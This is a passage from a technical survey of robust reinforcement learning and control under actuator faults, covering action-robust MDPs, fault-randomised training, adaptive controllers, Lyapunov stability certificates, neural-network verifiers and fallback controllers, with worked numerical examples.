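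The best policy is the one with the highest expected return against the adversary that harms it most. Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to sudden pushes and the NR-MDP to a constant opposing force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

The choice between an NR-MDP and a PR-MDP can change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent and the adversary can each command up to one unit of sideways movement per step on the cliff path. In an NR-MDP with $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can push the agent at most 0.1 units towards the edge. The agent can cancel this push by always aiming one-ninth of a unit inland, since $0.9 \times 1/9 = 0.1$. It can therefore follow the cliff path without falling. In a PR-MDP with the same $\alpha$, the cliff path is worth −30.45.

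### Finding the robust policy

Tessler and colleagues solve the PR-MDP by policy iteration, which improves the two policies in turn:

1. Fix the adversary. Its actions are now part of the environment, so finding the agent's best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.
2. Compute the value $v(s)$ of every state, which is the expected return from $s$ under these two policies.
3. In each state, find the action $b$ that minimises $r(s,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$, and move the adversary's policy a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards always choosing it.
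4. Repeat until the policies stop changing.

In the cliff example with $\alpha$ at 2 per cent, suppose the adversary starts out harmless, always stepping forwards. The agent's best policy is then the cliff path, which has a value of 6. With $\eta = 1$, the adversary switches to stepping over the edge. The value of the cliff path falls to −2.23, so the agent takes the detour, and neither policy changes again.

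Tessler and colleagues prove that the values approach the optimal robust values $v^*$ at a guaranteed rate:

$$\|v_k - v^*\|_\infty \le (1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\|v_{k-1}-v^*\|_\infty.$$

Here $v_k$ contains the values after round $k$, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest error in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 1$, the guaranteed bound on the error halves every 69 rounds. With $\eta = 0.1$, halving the bound takes 693 rounds, although Tessler and colleagues expect these smaller updates to be less sensitive to estimation errors.

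The values approach $v^*$ from above because, before they converge, the adversary does less damage than the worst possible one. Stopping early therefore overstates the agent's robustness, as in the cliff example, where the first round gives a value of 6.

### Why the noisy version may need a randomised policy

In a PR-MDP, only one of the two actions takes effect at each step. The expected value of a step is therefore a sum of two terms:

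$$(1-\alpha)\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]\big) + \alpha\big(r(s,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,b]\big).$$

The agent's action $a$ appears only in the first term and the adversary's action $b$ only in the second, so the best $a$ doesn't depend on $b$. The agent therefore always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state.

In an NR-MDP the executed action mixes the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $b$, so the best choice of one can depend on the other. Tessler and colleagues give an example with a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. Let $\alpha = 0.2$. If the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, the executed action is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ and the reward is 0.36. If the agent chooses 1 or −1 by tossing a coin, the adversary can't know which sign would reduce the reward.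 Its best choice is 0, and the reward is $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

This protection works only if the adversary chooses without seeing the result of the coin toss. A worn motor that always delivers 60 per cent of its command would reduce 1 to 0.6 and −1 to −0.6, and the reward would be 0.36 either way.

The NR-MDP is also harder to solve because the third step of the algorithm requires solving a small game between the two players in each state, rather than searching for one bad action as in the PR-MDP.

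### The link to robust Markov decision processes

In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set of possible transition functions and rewards, and the agent maximises its return under the worst of them. Tessler and colleagues show that the PR-MDP is a special case. Each adversary policy $\bar\pi$ produces one possible transition function,

$$(1-\alpha)\,P(s'\mid s,a) + \alpha\,P(s'\mid s,\bar\pi(s)),$$

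together with a matching reward function. The single number $\alpha$ therefore defines the whole set, and the designer doesn't have to work out which masses, friction levels or other model errors to include.

This convenient set leaves out some important failures. The adversary's interference depends only on the current state, so it can't represent a delayed command, which depends on earlier actions. Each PR-MDP failure is also independent of the others. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability that the next ten actions all fail is one in ten billion, so the agent almost never trains on an actuator that stays stuck.

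### Experiments with neural networks

For problems too large for exact policy iteration, Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. The robust version adds a third network for the adversary, and the critic estimates the return of the agent and adversary together. The convergence proof no longer applies, because neural networks only approximate the values. The agent and adversary networks are deterministic, so they can't represent the randomised policies that an NR-MDP may need.

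Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments on tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They chose their settings on Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, trying five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2. They trained each configuration with five random seeds and ran each final policy 100 times, without an adversary but with robot masses not used in training. The PR-MDP version worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR-MDP version was often competitive, but its performance varied unpredictably with small changes in its settings.

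They then fixed $\alpha$ at 0.1 and moved to other tasks without further tuning. In most of them, both robust versions outperformed ordinary DDPG when random actions replaced some of the chosen ones. Both versions also earned higher returns without perturbations. The paper reports these returns only in plots, so it gives no exact figure for the gain.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that robust training acts as a regulariser, keeping a policy from relying too heavily on details of its training environment. Exploration may also explain part of the gain. On Hopper, the PR-MDP version beat the baseline even without the random noise that DDPG normally adds to explore, since the adversary's actions supplied enough variety. The PR-MDP version lost its gain when the adversary affected only the learning updates and not data collection. The NR-MDP version kept most of its gain in the same test.

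The PR-MDP version did worse than ordinary DDPG at balancing an inverted pendulum, possibly because an adversary with $\alpha = 0.1$ was too strong for the agent to learn to balance at all. Training a stronger adversary by giving it more updates than the agent also reduced performance.

These tests used random replacement actions and altered masses, which are much milder than the worst case in the objective. They are evidence that the training helps against ordinary disturbances, but they do not show how the policies would perform against the most damaging adversary.

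### Guarantees in small finite problems

Policy iteration needs a known model of the environment or a separate solver for each round. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for the PR-MDP that learns the model from experience, with a guaranteed limit on how much experience it needs. The algorithm, Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC), applies to problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and runs of $H$ steps.

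In such problems, the robust value at step $h$ follows from the values of the possible actions:

$$V_h(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q_h(s,a) + \alpha\min_b Q_h(s,b),$$

where $Q_h(s,a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ plus the robust value of the state it leads to. Starting from the last step and working backwards gives the value of every state. On the cliff path with $\alpha = 0.01$, the value is 6 after the last step on the edge, and it falls to 4.94, 3.89, 2.85 and finally 1.82 at the start of the path, as in the table above.

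The true $Q$ values are unknown, so ARRLC keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each. The agent chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and the simulated adversary chooses the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate. After each run, the algorithm updates its model and recalculates both estimates, which move closer together as it gathers data.

The two estimates at the starting state form the certificate. With high probability, the interval between them contains both the policy's worst-case value and the highest worst-case value any policy could achieve. A certificate of 1.9 to 2.3, for example, would mean the policy is worth at least 1.9 against the adversary and at most 0.4 less than the optimum. The algorithm returns the policy with the narrowest interval.

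To come within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the optimum, ARRLC needs a number of training runs proportional to

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better in general, even for ordinary reinforcement learning, so training for robustness requires essentially no more data by this measure. Earlier general-purpose algorithms for two-player games need more data by a factor of $A$ or $H^2$. Liu and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't build a model, but its bound is larger by a factor of $H^2$.

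The experiments with ARRLC used a 4-by-12 cliff grid and an inverted pendulum, with $\alpha = 0.2$ in training and runs of up to 100 steps. During testing, the replacement actions were either random or always the same harmful one, such as a step towards the cliff. ARRLC generally earned much higher rewards than a similar algorithm without robust training, and it learned faster than an earlier robust method.

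The guarantee is too loose to be practical even on this small grid. With 48 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and $\epsilon = 1$, the expression above comes to 192 million runs, without the constants and logarithms. Training took about 5 seconds per 100 runs, so 192 million would take roughly 111 days. A drone has far more states, since dividing each of 12 state components into only 10 ranges gives $10^{12}$ states.

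### Training with random faults

If engineers know which failures to expect, they can train the agent on them. In fault randomisation, they randomly sample a fault, its severity and its starting time from the fault model for each training run, and train the agent to maximise its average return over all runs. The resulting policy is often a compromise, because the same policy has to cope with every fault.

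The one-number system used earlier to compare stability margins illustrates this. With a gain of $k$ and an actuator that delivers a fraction $e$ of each command, the state multiplies by $1.2 - ek$ per step. Suppose that half the training runs have a healthy actuator ($e = 1$) and half have one at half strength ($e = 0.5$). The gain with the smallest average squared error after one step is

$$k = \frac{1.2\,(1+0.5)}{1^2+0.5^2} = 1.44.$$

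The table compares the random-fault policy with one trained only on healthy runs and one that is given the actuator's strength. Each entry is the factor by which the state is multiplied at each step, so values closer to 0 are better. Neither the random-fault policy nor the informed policy was prepared for quarter strength, and the informed policy treats it as half strength.

| Policy | Full strength | Half strength | Quarter strength |
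|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on healthy runs, $k = 1.2$ | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Trained on random faults, $k = 1.44$ | −0.24 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Told the strength, $k = 1.2$ or $2.4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Training on random faults improves performance at half strength but makes it slightly worse at full strength. It also helps a little at quarter strength, but only because that fault resembles the one seen in training. The informed policy avoids this trade-off but needs correct information about the actuator. If it uses $k = 2.4$ when the actuator is healthy, each step multiplies the state by −1.2, so its magnitude grows without bound.

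### Training with delays

Random delays create the same problem. Suppose that every command in this system arrives one step late and that the state starts at 1. A policy that reacts only to the current state with a gain of 0.7 takes 14 steps to settle within 0.1 of the target. A policy that remembers its last command can predict the next state and correct that instead:

$$u_t = -1.2\,(1.2\,x_t + u_{t-1}).$$

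The state then goes from 1 to 1.2 and then to exactly 0, so recovery takes two steps.

The same policy fails if the delay disappears, because its predictions are then wrong. The state goes through 1, −0.24, 1.79, −2.92 and 6.77, and the swings eventually more than double at each step. Training with only one delay can therefore produce a policy that is unsafe when the hardware works better than expected. Training with a range of delays avoids this if the policy has enough information to tell which delay is present. In this example one observation is enough, because after the first command the state is 1.2 with the delay and −0.24 without it.

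Lost commands also make the predictions wrong, but less seriously. If the first command never arrives, the policy still includes it in its prediction and sends no correction at the next step. The state rises to 1.73 before a new correction takes effect, and recovery takes four steps instead of two. An acknowledgement from the actuator would remove one of the extra steps.

### Inferring the fault from recent history

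Real robots rarely receive a message that a motor has lost half its strength, but a policy with a memory can often infer it. In the one-number system without delay, the next state is $1.2\,x_t + e\,u_t$, so the actuator strength follows from two successive states:

$$e = \frac{x_{t+1} - 1.2\,x_t}{u_t}.$$

Disturbances make this estimate unreliable when the commands are small. Suppose a healthy actuator receives the command −0.06 at $x_t = 0.05$, and a gust adds 0.03. The next state is 0.03, and the formula gives a strength of 0.5. A longer history averages out such errors, but the policy then takes longer to detect a new fault.

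Vernade and colleagues describe a related difficulty in control engineering. Accurate estimates usually require the system to keep moving in varied ways, but a controller's job is to hold it steady, so better control may yield less information about the actuators.

Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a policy of this kind for Kyon, a four-legged robot that weighs 68 kg. The faults were partial or complete losses of motor power that began at a random moment in a run. The simulator knows which joints are faulty, but the robot does not. Their training method uses the simulator's information as follows:

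1. During training, the critic receives the true fault status along with motor torques, foot contacts and other quantities that the deployed policy will not have. A neural network compresses all this into a short list of numbers, $r_t$.
2. The policy receives only a recent history of its own sensor readings and commands. Another network compresses them into a list of the same length, $\hat r_t$.
3. Besides the usual objective, training minimises the average of $(\hat r_t - r_t)^2$, so the policy learns to reconstruct the critic's summary from its own history.
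4. After training, the robot uses the policy without the critic.

The policy's inputs include the gap between the requested and measured joint angles. A weak motor widens this gap. In Deng and colleagues' study of a robot hand, the same kind of signal improved the fault-adapting policy.

Small robots often recover from a fault by taking rapid steps, but a heavy robot has too much inertia and too little spare motor power for this. Gravina and colleagues therefore let the policy adjust how often the robot steps, as well as its joint positions. The reward for well-timed steps excludes faulty legs, so the policy can learn its own way to use a weakened leg. Some earlier methods penalise any contact between an impaired leg and the ground, which can rule out useful movements.

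The tests covered uneven terrain in simulation and flat ground on the real robot. In simulation, the policy received the height of the ground around each foot, which a real robot would have to estimate with cameras or laser scanners. The faults were all losses of power, so the tests do not cover a jammed joint or a late command.

Their review of earlier work describes several other ways to use fault information. In teacher–student training, a teacher policy learns with full access to the simulator, and a student policy with only the robot's sensors then learns to imitate it. Other systems estimate the fault explicitly and pass the estimate to the policy, or switch between separate policies trained for healthy and faulty robots. An explicit estimate is easier for operators to inspect, while a single policy for both conditions avoids a sharp switch between two ways of moving.

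*FT-WBC* (2026), which studies legged robots that also manipulate objects, notes that robustness to a predefined set of faults does not fully extend to other faults. It adds that most earlier work aimed only to keep the robot walking. A leg fault can also affect what the robot's arm can reach, so a robot that stays upright may still fail at its task. Tests of fault-tolerant policies should therefore report separate results for healthy runs, faults used in training, and kinds of fault left out of training.

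### An adaptive controller beneath a fixed policy

Instead of training one policy for every condition, engineers can leave the policy unchanged and let a simpler controller adapt beneath it. Vernade and colleagues demonstrate this on the simulated Half-Cheetah, which has six joints. The policy, trained with the SAC algorithm, outputs desired joint angles, and the low-level controller turns them into motor commands:

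$$a = k_r\,r + k_\theta\,\theta + k_{\dot\theta}\,\dot\theta.$$

Here $r$ is the desired angle, $\theta$ is the actual angle and $\dot\theta$ is its rate of change. Vernade and colleagues recorded 200,000 steps during normal running and fitted a linear model of how each joint responds. The controller then compares each movement with the model's prediction and adjusts its gains to reduce the difference, a method called model-reference adaptive control (MRAC).

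The one-number system gives a simple version. Let the desired behaviour be to halve the state at each step, which a healthy actuator achieves with $k = 0.7$. After each step, the controller updates its gain by

$$k \leftarrow k + g\,x_t\,(x_{t+1} - 0.5\,x_t),$$

where $g$ sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose the actuator drops to half strength and a push moves the state to 1. With $g = 1$, the gain rises to 1.05 after one step and levels off at about 1.23. Full compensation would need 1.4, but the state has nearly reached its target by then, so there is too little error left to learn from. The next push would raise the gain further.

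Fast adaptation can itself cause instability. If the push moves the state to 3, the same rule raises the gain to 3.85 and then cuts it to −4.1, and the state diverges.

In the Half-Cheetah experiment, Vernade and colleagues halved the friction in all six joints, as lubrication might, after the policy had run for 200,000 steps. A policy that commanded the motors directly then performed drastically worse. Adding a fixed low-level controller helped only slightly, but an adaptive one restored normal joint behaviour, and the robot ran well again.

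This success required compromises. The controller adapted only the gain for joint speed, with a step size of $10^{-7}$ to prevent instability. Because the robot's contact with the ground is too complex for the linear model, the controller compared only one step at a time. That change removes the theoretical guarantees MRAC has for linear systems.

The method works when the robot can keep its old gait and only the motor commands need to change. It could plausibly compensate for a weakened motor that is still strong enough for that gait, though the experiment tested only a change in friction. A jammed joint can't reach its desired angles at any gain setting, so the policy would have to find a new gait. Control researchers have developed adaptive methods that estimate unknown delays during operation, but this controller does not include one.

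### Is worst-case training too cautious?

Critics of worst-case training object that real faults are not timed or directed to do the most harm. In the cliff example, suppose that 2 per cent of steps fail, but each failed step goes in one of four random directions, so only a quarter of failures lead over the edge. Ignoring the extra time that other failures cause, the cliff path is then worth about 3.90. An agent trained against an adversary still takes the detour and earns 1.90 less per run than it would on the cliff path.

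Optimism can reduce performance more than caution does. If a steady wind pushes every failed step over the edge, an agent trained on failed steps in random directions takes the cliff path and averages −2.23, 4.23 below the detour. Caution is therefore most justified when faults are poorly understood and failures have serious consequences.

In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, robust training improved normal performance in most tasks, which is partial evidence against the critics' view, but the pendulum result supports it. The adversary's weight has to suit the task, and $\alpha = 0.1$ is severe for a machine that rarely fails.

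Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, make the trade-off adjustable. Their adversary can change every action by up to a fixed amount. Instead of training a separate adversary network, the method searches for the change that most reduces a robust critic's estimate of the return. For deterministic policies, training then maximises

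$$\omega\,Q(s,\pi(s)) + (1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\pi(s)+\delta^*),$$

where $Q$ estimates the return without interference, $Q_{\text{adv}}$ estimates it under the worst interference, and $\delta^*$ is the worst change to the current action. At $\omega = 1$ only normal performance counts, and at $\omega = 0$ only robustness does.

The two goals sometimes require conflicting changes to the policy. Suppose normal performance improves fastest in the direction $(1, 0)$ of the network's weights, and robustness improves fastest in the direction $(-1, 1)$. Their average, $(0, 0.5)$, improves robustness but not normal performance. Nie and colleagues remove from each direction the part that opposes the other, which leaves $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$. A small step along the new average, $(0.25, 0.75)$, improves both. They report that the method makes policies more robust while maintaining normal performance.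 However, this correction can't help where every robust policy must sacrifice some normal performance, as in the cliff example.

Worst-case training of this kind is not cautious enough, because its objective assumes the worst adversary but still averages over runs. At a failure probability of 0.5 per cent, the robust choice in the example is the cliff path, although it ends in a fall in 2 per cent of runs. If that is unacceptable, the designer has to limit the probability of a fall directly or increase the penalty for falling. With a penalty of 1,000 per fall, for instance, the detour becomes the better choice once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.1 per cent.

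The PR-MDP also underestimates lasting faults because it treats each failure as independent. An agent trained this way can be overcautious about single bad steps and still have no useful response to a motor that stays weak. Developers who expect both kinds of failure can include persistent faults in some training runs and give the policy enough memory to recognise them.

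## Proofs of stability and fallback controllers

Training against faults can make a policy more robust, but tests cover only the runs tried. A stability proof can cover every state in a region, including untested ones. The proof holds only under its assumptions, so the system still needs a fallback controller for when they fail.

### The condition that V must meet

The standard tool for proving stability is the Lyapunov function $V$ described earlier, which is zero only at the target and works like the energy of a pendulum with friction: if it keeps falling, the system must settle. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, require it to fall by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$ at every step:

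$$V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x),$$

where $g(x)$ is the state that follows $x$ under the policy.

The condition usually holds only in part of the state space, so the proof must also show that runs stay in that part. Li and colleagues choose a box of states and a level $\rho$, and certify the states in the box where $V(x) < \rho$. From each of these states, $V$ must fall as required and the next state must lie in the box. The next state then has $V$ below $\rho$, so it is also in the certified region, and the same argument applies to every later step.

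In the one-number example from the section on stability criteria, the state grows by 20 per cent per step without control, and the actuator can push by at most 1. With a gain of 0.7 and $V(x) = x^2$, the condition holds up to $|x| = 3.98$ for $\kappa = 0.1$ and up to $|x| = 4.88$ for $\kappa = 0.01$. Both certified regions are smaller than the true region of attraction, which extends to $|x| = 5$, and requiring faster recovery (a larger $\kappa$) shrinks the certified region further.

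A walking robot has no resting point, so engineers can instead use a barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. If $h$ never falls by more than a fixed fraction of its value in one step, it cannot become negative, so the robot stays in the safe set.

### A learner and a verifier

In systems with several state components, a suitable $V$ is hard to guess. Researchers therefore train a neural network to represent it, often together with the policy, in a loop:

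1. The learner adjusts $V$ until the condition holds at a sample of states.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a counterexample, a state where the condition fails.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and tries again.
4. If the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, $V$ is a certificate.

The verifier can also run out of time, which proves nothing either way.

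Suppose commands in the one-number system arrive one step late, and ignore the actuator limit. With a gain of 0.7, the next state is $1.2x - 0.7y$, where $x$ is the present state and $y$ the previous one. The learner first proposes $V = x^2 + y^2$. The verifier returns the counterexample $x = 1$, $y = 0$. One step later $x = 1.2$ and $y = 1$, so $V$ has risen from 1 to 2.44. The policy is stable, so the fault lies in the proposed function. The learner then tries $V = x^2 - xy + 0.6y^2$, which falls from 1 to 0.84 at the same state. In general, one step changes it by

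$$-0.16x^2 + 0.02xy - 0.11y^2,$$

which is negative everywhere except at zero. The loop ends with a proof.

Li and colleagues point out that this method often needs carefully chosen starting weights and can produce networks that are hard to verify. An alternative, certified training, uses the verifier's bounds as the training signal, so the learner improves the worst case over small boxes of states as well as the result at single points. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the resulting model was five times faster to verify.

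### How a verifier covers infinitely many states

The verifier $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN computes a guaranteed lower bound on a quantity over a box of states. If the bound is positive, the quantity is positive throughout the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and computes a bound for each part. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

Suppose the verifier has to show that the state $x$ shrinks everywhere between 1.5 and 4, where the next state is $1.2x - 1$. This means showing that the difference $x - (1.2x - 1)$ is positive. Interval arithmetic bounds the two parts separately. The present state is at least 1.5 and the next is at most 3.8, so the difference is at least −2.3, which is inconclusive. Splitting the range into 25 equal pieces gives a tight enough bound. On the last piece, from 3.9 to 4, the difference is at least $3.9 - 3.8 = 0.1$, and the other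 pieces give larger values. A linear bound needs no splitting because it accounts for both parts depending on the same $x$. It gives $1 - 0.2x$, which is at least 0.2 over the whole range.

The number of boxes is the main obstacle in larger systems. Splitting each component into 25 pieces gives 625 boxes for a system with two components and about $6 \times 10^{16}$ for a drone with 12. Verifiers split only where they have to, but the number of boxes can still grow very quickly. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the splitting by also bounding how sharply the network's output can curve, though each box takes slightly more computation.

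### Certificates for random faults

If the system loses commands at random, $V$ cannot fall at every step, because the state grows whenever a command goes missing. It is enough that $V$ does not rise on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t\big] \le V(x_t).$$

Mathematicians call a sequence of values with this property a supermartingale. If $V$ is never negative, the property limits the probability of ever reaching a dangerous level $c$:

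$$\mathbb{P}\big(V(x_t) \ge c \text{ for some } t\big) \le \frac{V(x_0)}{c}.$$

This follows from stopping each run when $V$ first reaches $c$ and keeping its value from then on. The other runs continue until step $T$. The average of $V$ still cannot rise, so at step $T$ it is at most $V(x_0)$. Each stopped run contributes at least $c$ to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. The fraction of stopped runs is therefore at most $V(x_0)/c$. Since this holds for every $T$, it holds for runs of any length. The condition on $V$ only has to hold where $V$ is below $c$, because what happens after a run reaches $c$ does not affect the argument.

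In the one-number system with a gain of 0.7 and the actuator limit of 1, suppose each command is lost independently with probability 0.1, and the actuator does nothing when that happens. The state starts at $x = 1$, and $|x| \ge 4$ counts as unsafe. All three functions in this table meet the condition where $|x| < 4$, but their bounds differ greatly.

| Function | Bound on the probability of ever reaching 4 |
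|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | $1/4$ = 25 per cent |
| $x^2$ | $1/16$ = 6.25 per cent |
| $x^6$ | $1/4096$ ≈ 0.024 per cent |

The condition is hardest to meet near 4, where a delivered command multiplies the state by 0.95 and a lost one multiplies it by 1.2. The average of $x^6$ therefore changes by a factor of $0.9 \times 0.95^6 + 0.1 \times 1.2^6 \approx 0.96$. For $x^8$ the factor is 1.03, so the proof fails. Even the best bound may be very pessimistic, because the quickest way from 1 to 4 takes eight lost commands in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 100 million. A high bound from a valid certificate may therefore reflect a poorly chosen function rather than a dangerous policy.

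Continuing disturbances prevent $V$ from falling when the state is near the target. If $V$ rises by at most $\delta$ per step on average, the same argument over $T$ steps gives a bound of $(V(x_0) + \delta T)/c$. With $V(x_0) = 1$, $c = 4096$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 0.27 per cent for 1,000 steps and 2.5 per cent for 10,000. For long outages, the state must also include whether the link is down, since the chance of losing the next command depends on it.

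*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses neural networks to address this random setting. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) uses a different method to bound probabilities for controllers whose faulty actuators may not carry out the chosen action. The method divides the state space into regions, finds the actions the network can choose in each, and computes an upper bound on the failure probability over a fixed number of steps. Splitting the regions further tightens the bounds. In a cart-pole balancing task, the upper bounds were close to zero for large parts of the state space.

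### What researchers have certified

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) includes an explicit execution failure in its proof. The system is an inverted pendulum whose motor can barely hold it horizontal. The controller has two internal variables, so the closed loop has four state components. One experiment adds an unknown torque of up to 10 per cent of the motor's limit. In the other, the motor delivers between 75 and 125 per cent of each command, and the error can change at every step. The table gives the certified area, in radians times radians per second, and the total computing time.

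| Method | Area with added torque | Time | Area with inaccurate motor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method based on quadratic bounds | 0.16 | 2 seconds | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| Same controller and $V$, checked with $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN | 8.2 | 9 minutes | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| Trained $V$, same controller | 10.8 | 36 minutes | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
| Trained $V$ and trained controller | 12.5 | 32 minutes | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

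For scale, an ellipse extending 1 radian and 4 radians per second either side of upright has an area of about 12.6. Most of the improvement came from checking the same controller with a better verifier, and training added about half as much again in the first experiment. For the fully trained system with added torque, a search for counterexamples found none within an area of 13.1, so the verifier's approximations excluded only about 5 per cent of the region.

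The areas may slightly overstate the controller's stability. A pendulum state counts as certified if at least one setting of the controller's internal variables puts the whole system in the certified region, but a real controller might start with a different setting. The added-torque experiment also certifies a limit on the disturbance's effect on the pendulum, but this limit is very loose, allowing a root-mean-square deviation of up to 7.5 (radians and radians per second combined) under the largest constant torque. The useful guarantee is that the pendulum never leaves the certified region.

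Other recent papers report larger gains, but not all provide the same kind of evidence. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods, and verification up to 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a general-purpose solver. Such ratios depend on the baseline. The 78-fold gain of Junnarkar and colleagues is so large partly because the older method certified almost nothing. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal to certify a controller for a system with three state variables, in which an iron ball is levitated.

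*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) studies a quadrotor in changing disturbances and supports its claimed region with a test of a million randomly chosen starting states, not a proof. Even if all million runs succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as about three starting states per million, at 95 per cent confidence. Those states could be close together, in a situation the drone meets often.

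The certified systems are still small. The pendulum has four state components and the planar quadrotor has six, while the simulated walker discussed earlier has 18.

### What a proof assumes

Any proof of this kind is about a model. Junnarkar and colleagues treat the pendulum's speed and acceleration as constant during each hundredth of a second, which is only approximately true. The quadrotor benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof there applies to the network, and it provides little evidence about a real drone unless someone also bounds the difference between the network and the drone.

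A small modelling error can make a stability certificate false. If the state of the one-number system really grows by 25 per cent per step instead of 20, its region of attraction ends at 4 instead of 5. The certificate that reached 4.88 is then false, because a state that starts at 4.5 moves to 4.625 even under the strongest possible push, and continues to grow.

Engineers can guard against such errors by treating them as disturbances. Li and colleagues give a condition for this. Suppose a disturbance adds at most $v$ to $V$ in one step, so that

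$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t) + v.$$

If $v \le \kappa\rho$, a run that starts with $V \le \rho$ stays there. In the example, with $V = |x|$ and $\rho = 3$, the policy shrinks the state by at least 13.3 per cent per step, so the disturbance limit is 0.4, the same as in the earlier calculation for the invariant set. The guarantee still holds with a modelling error smaller than 0.4, provided other disturbances do not push the total above that limit.

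The proof also holds only for faults within the limits of the fault model. The pendulum certificate covers a motor at 80 per cent of its strength but not one at 50 per cent. It does not cover lost commands, which deliver nothing. A late command falls within the 25 per cent limit only if it is close to the current one.

The proof also depends on assumptions about the software that runs the policy. The verifier models the policy with exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds the result of each operation. Compressing the network to fit a small onboard processor can change its actions much more than ordinary rounding does. The proof applies to only one set of weights, so every update needs a new proof. It also assumes that the program reads the right sensors, scales their values correctly and finishes each calculation on time. An error in any of these, or in the verifier itself, can invalidate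 the guarantee.

### Fallback controllers and the time they need

A fallback system combines a monitor that looks for signs of danger, a switching rule that determines when to take control from the learned policy, and a trusted controller designed only for safety, which might, for example, land a drone where it is. Because this controller can be simple, engineers can often prove more about it than about the policy it replaces. However, the switch must happen while recovery is still possible.

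The one-number system, $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$ with $u_t$ between −1 and 1, shows how little time there may be. The trusted controller can recover only from states below 5, considering positive states for simplicity. Suppose that detecting the fault and switching take three steps, during which no control acts. The state grows by a factor of $1.2^3 = 1.728$ in that time, so the alarm must sound below

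$$\frac{5}{1.728} \approx 2.89.$$

If the state is 2.8 when the countdown starts, it reaches 4.84 by the time the trusted controller takes over, and the controller needs another 18 steps at full strength to bring it below 1. If the state is 3 when the countdown starts, it reaches 5.18 and no controller can bring it back.

A faulty policy may also actively cause harm before the fallback controller takes over. The table compares a period of no control with one in which the policy pushes outwards at full strength.

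| Steps until the switch | Latest alarm, no control | Latest alarm, full push outwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 3.47 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 2.41 | None |

After four steps of full outward push, even a system that starts at its target reaches 5.37, so no threshold is low enough. Disturbances also reduce the available time. If they can reach 0.1 per step, the threshold for three steps without control falls from 2.89 to 2.39.

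A low threshold causes false alarms, with the fallback repeatedly taking over from a healthy policy that sometimes lets the state reach 2.5. Monitoring the actuator directly can help. At $x = 2$, a command of −1 should lead to 1.4, so a next state of 2.4 shows after one step that the command was lost, long before the state looks dangerous. Like the earlier estimates of actuator strength, this works less well near the target, where commands are small.

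### When the fallback shares the fault

Switching to a trusted controller does not repair a broken actuator, so the alarm threshold must account for the fault. If the actuator has only half its strength, the trusted controller can recover from states below 2.5, and if the switch takes three steps, the alarm must sound below 1.45. An operator who used the 2.89 calculated for a healthy actuator would switch too late, and no threshold works if the actuator is dead.

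Shared communication links cause similar problems, because one step of delay would destabilise a fallback controller with a gain of 1.2, though not one with a gain of 0.7. The fallback controller therefore needs its own evidence that it is stable while each fault is active. For the most serious faults, it needs separate hardware, such as a parachute or a mechanical brake.

### Counting the random actions an agent can survive

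A monitor could also estimate how many mistakes the agent can currently afford. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a number of random actions. The full account of the method, *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defines the criticality of a moment as the average return the agent would lose if random choices replaced its next $n$ actions:

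$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}[\text{return under the policy}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{return with } n \text{ random actions from } t].$$

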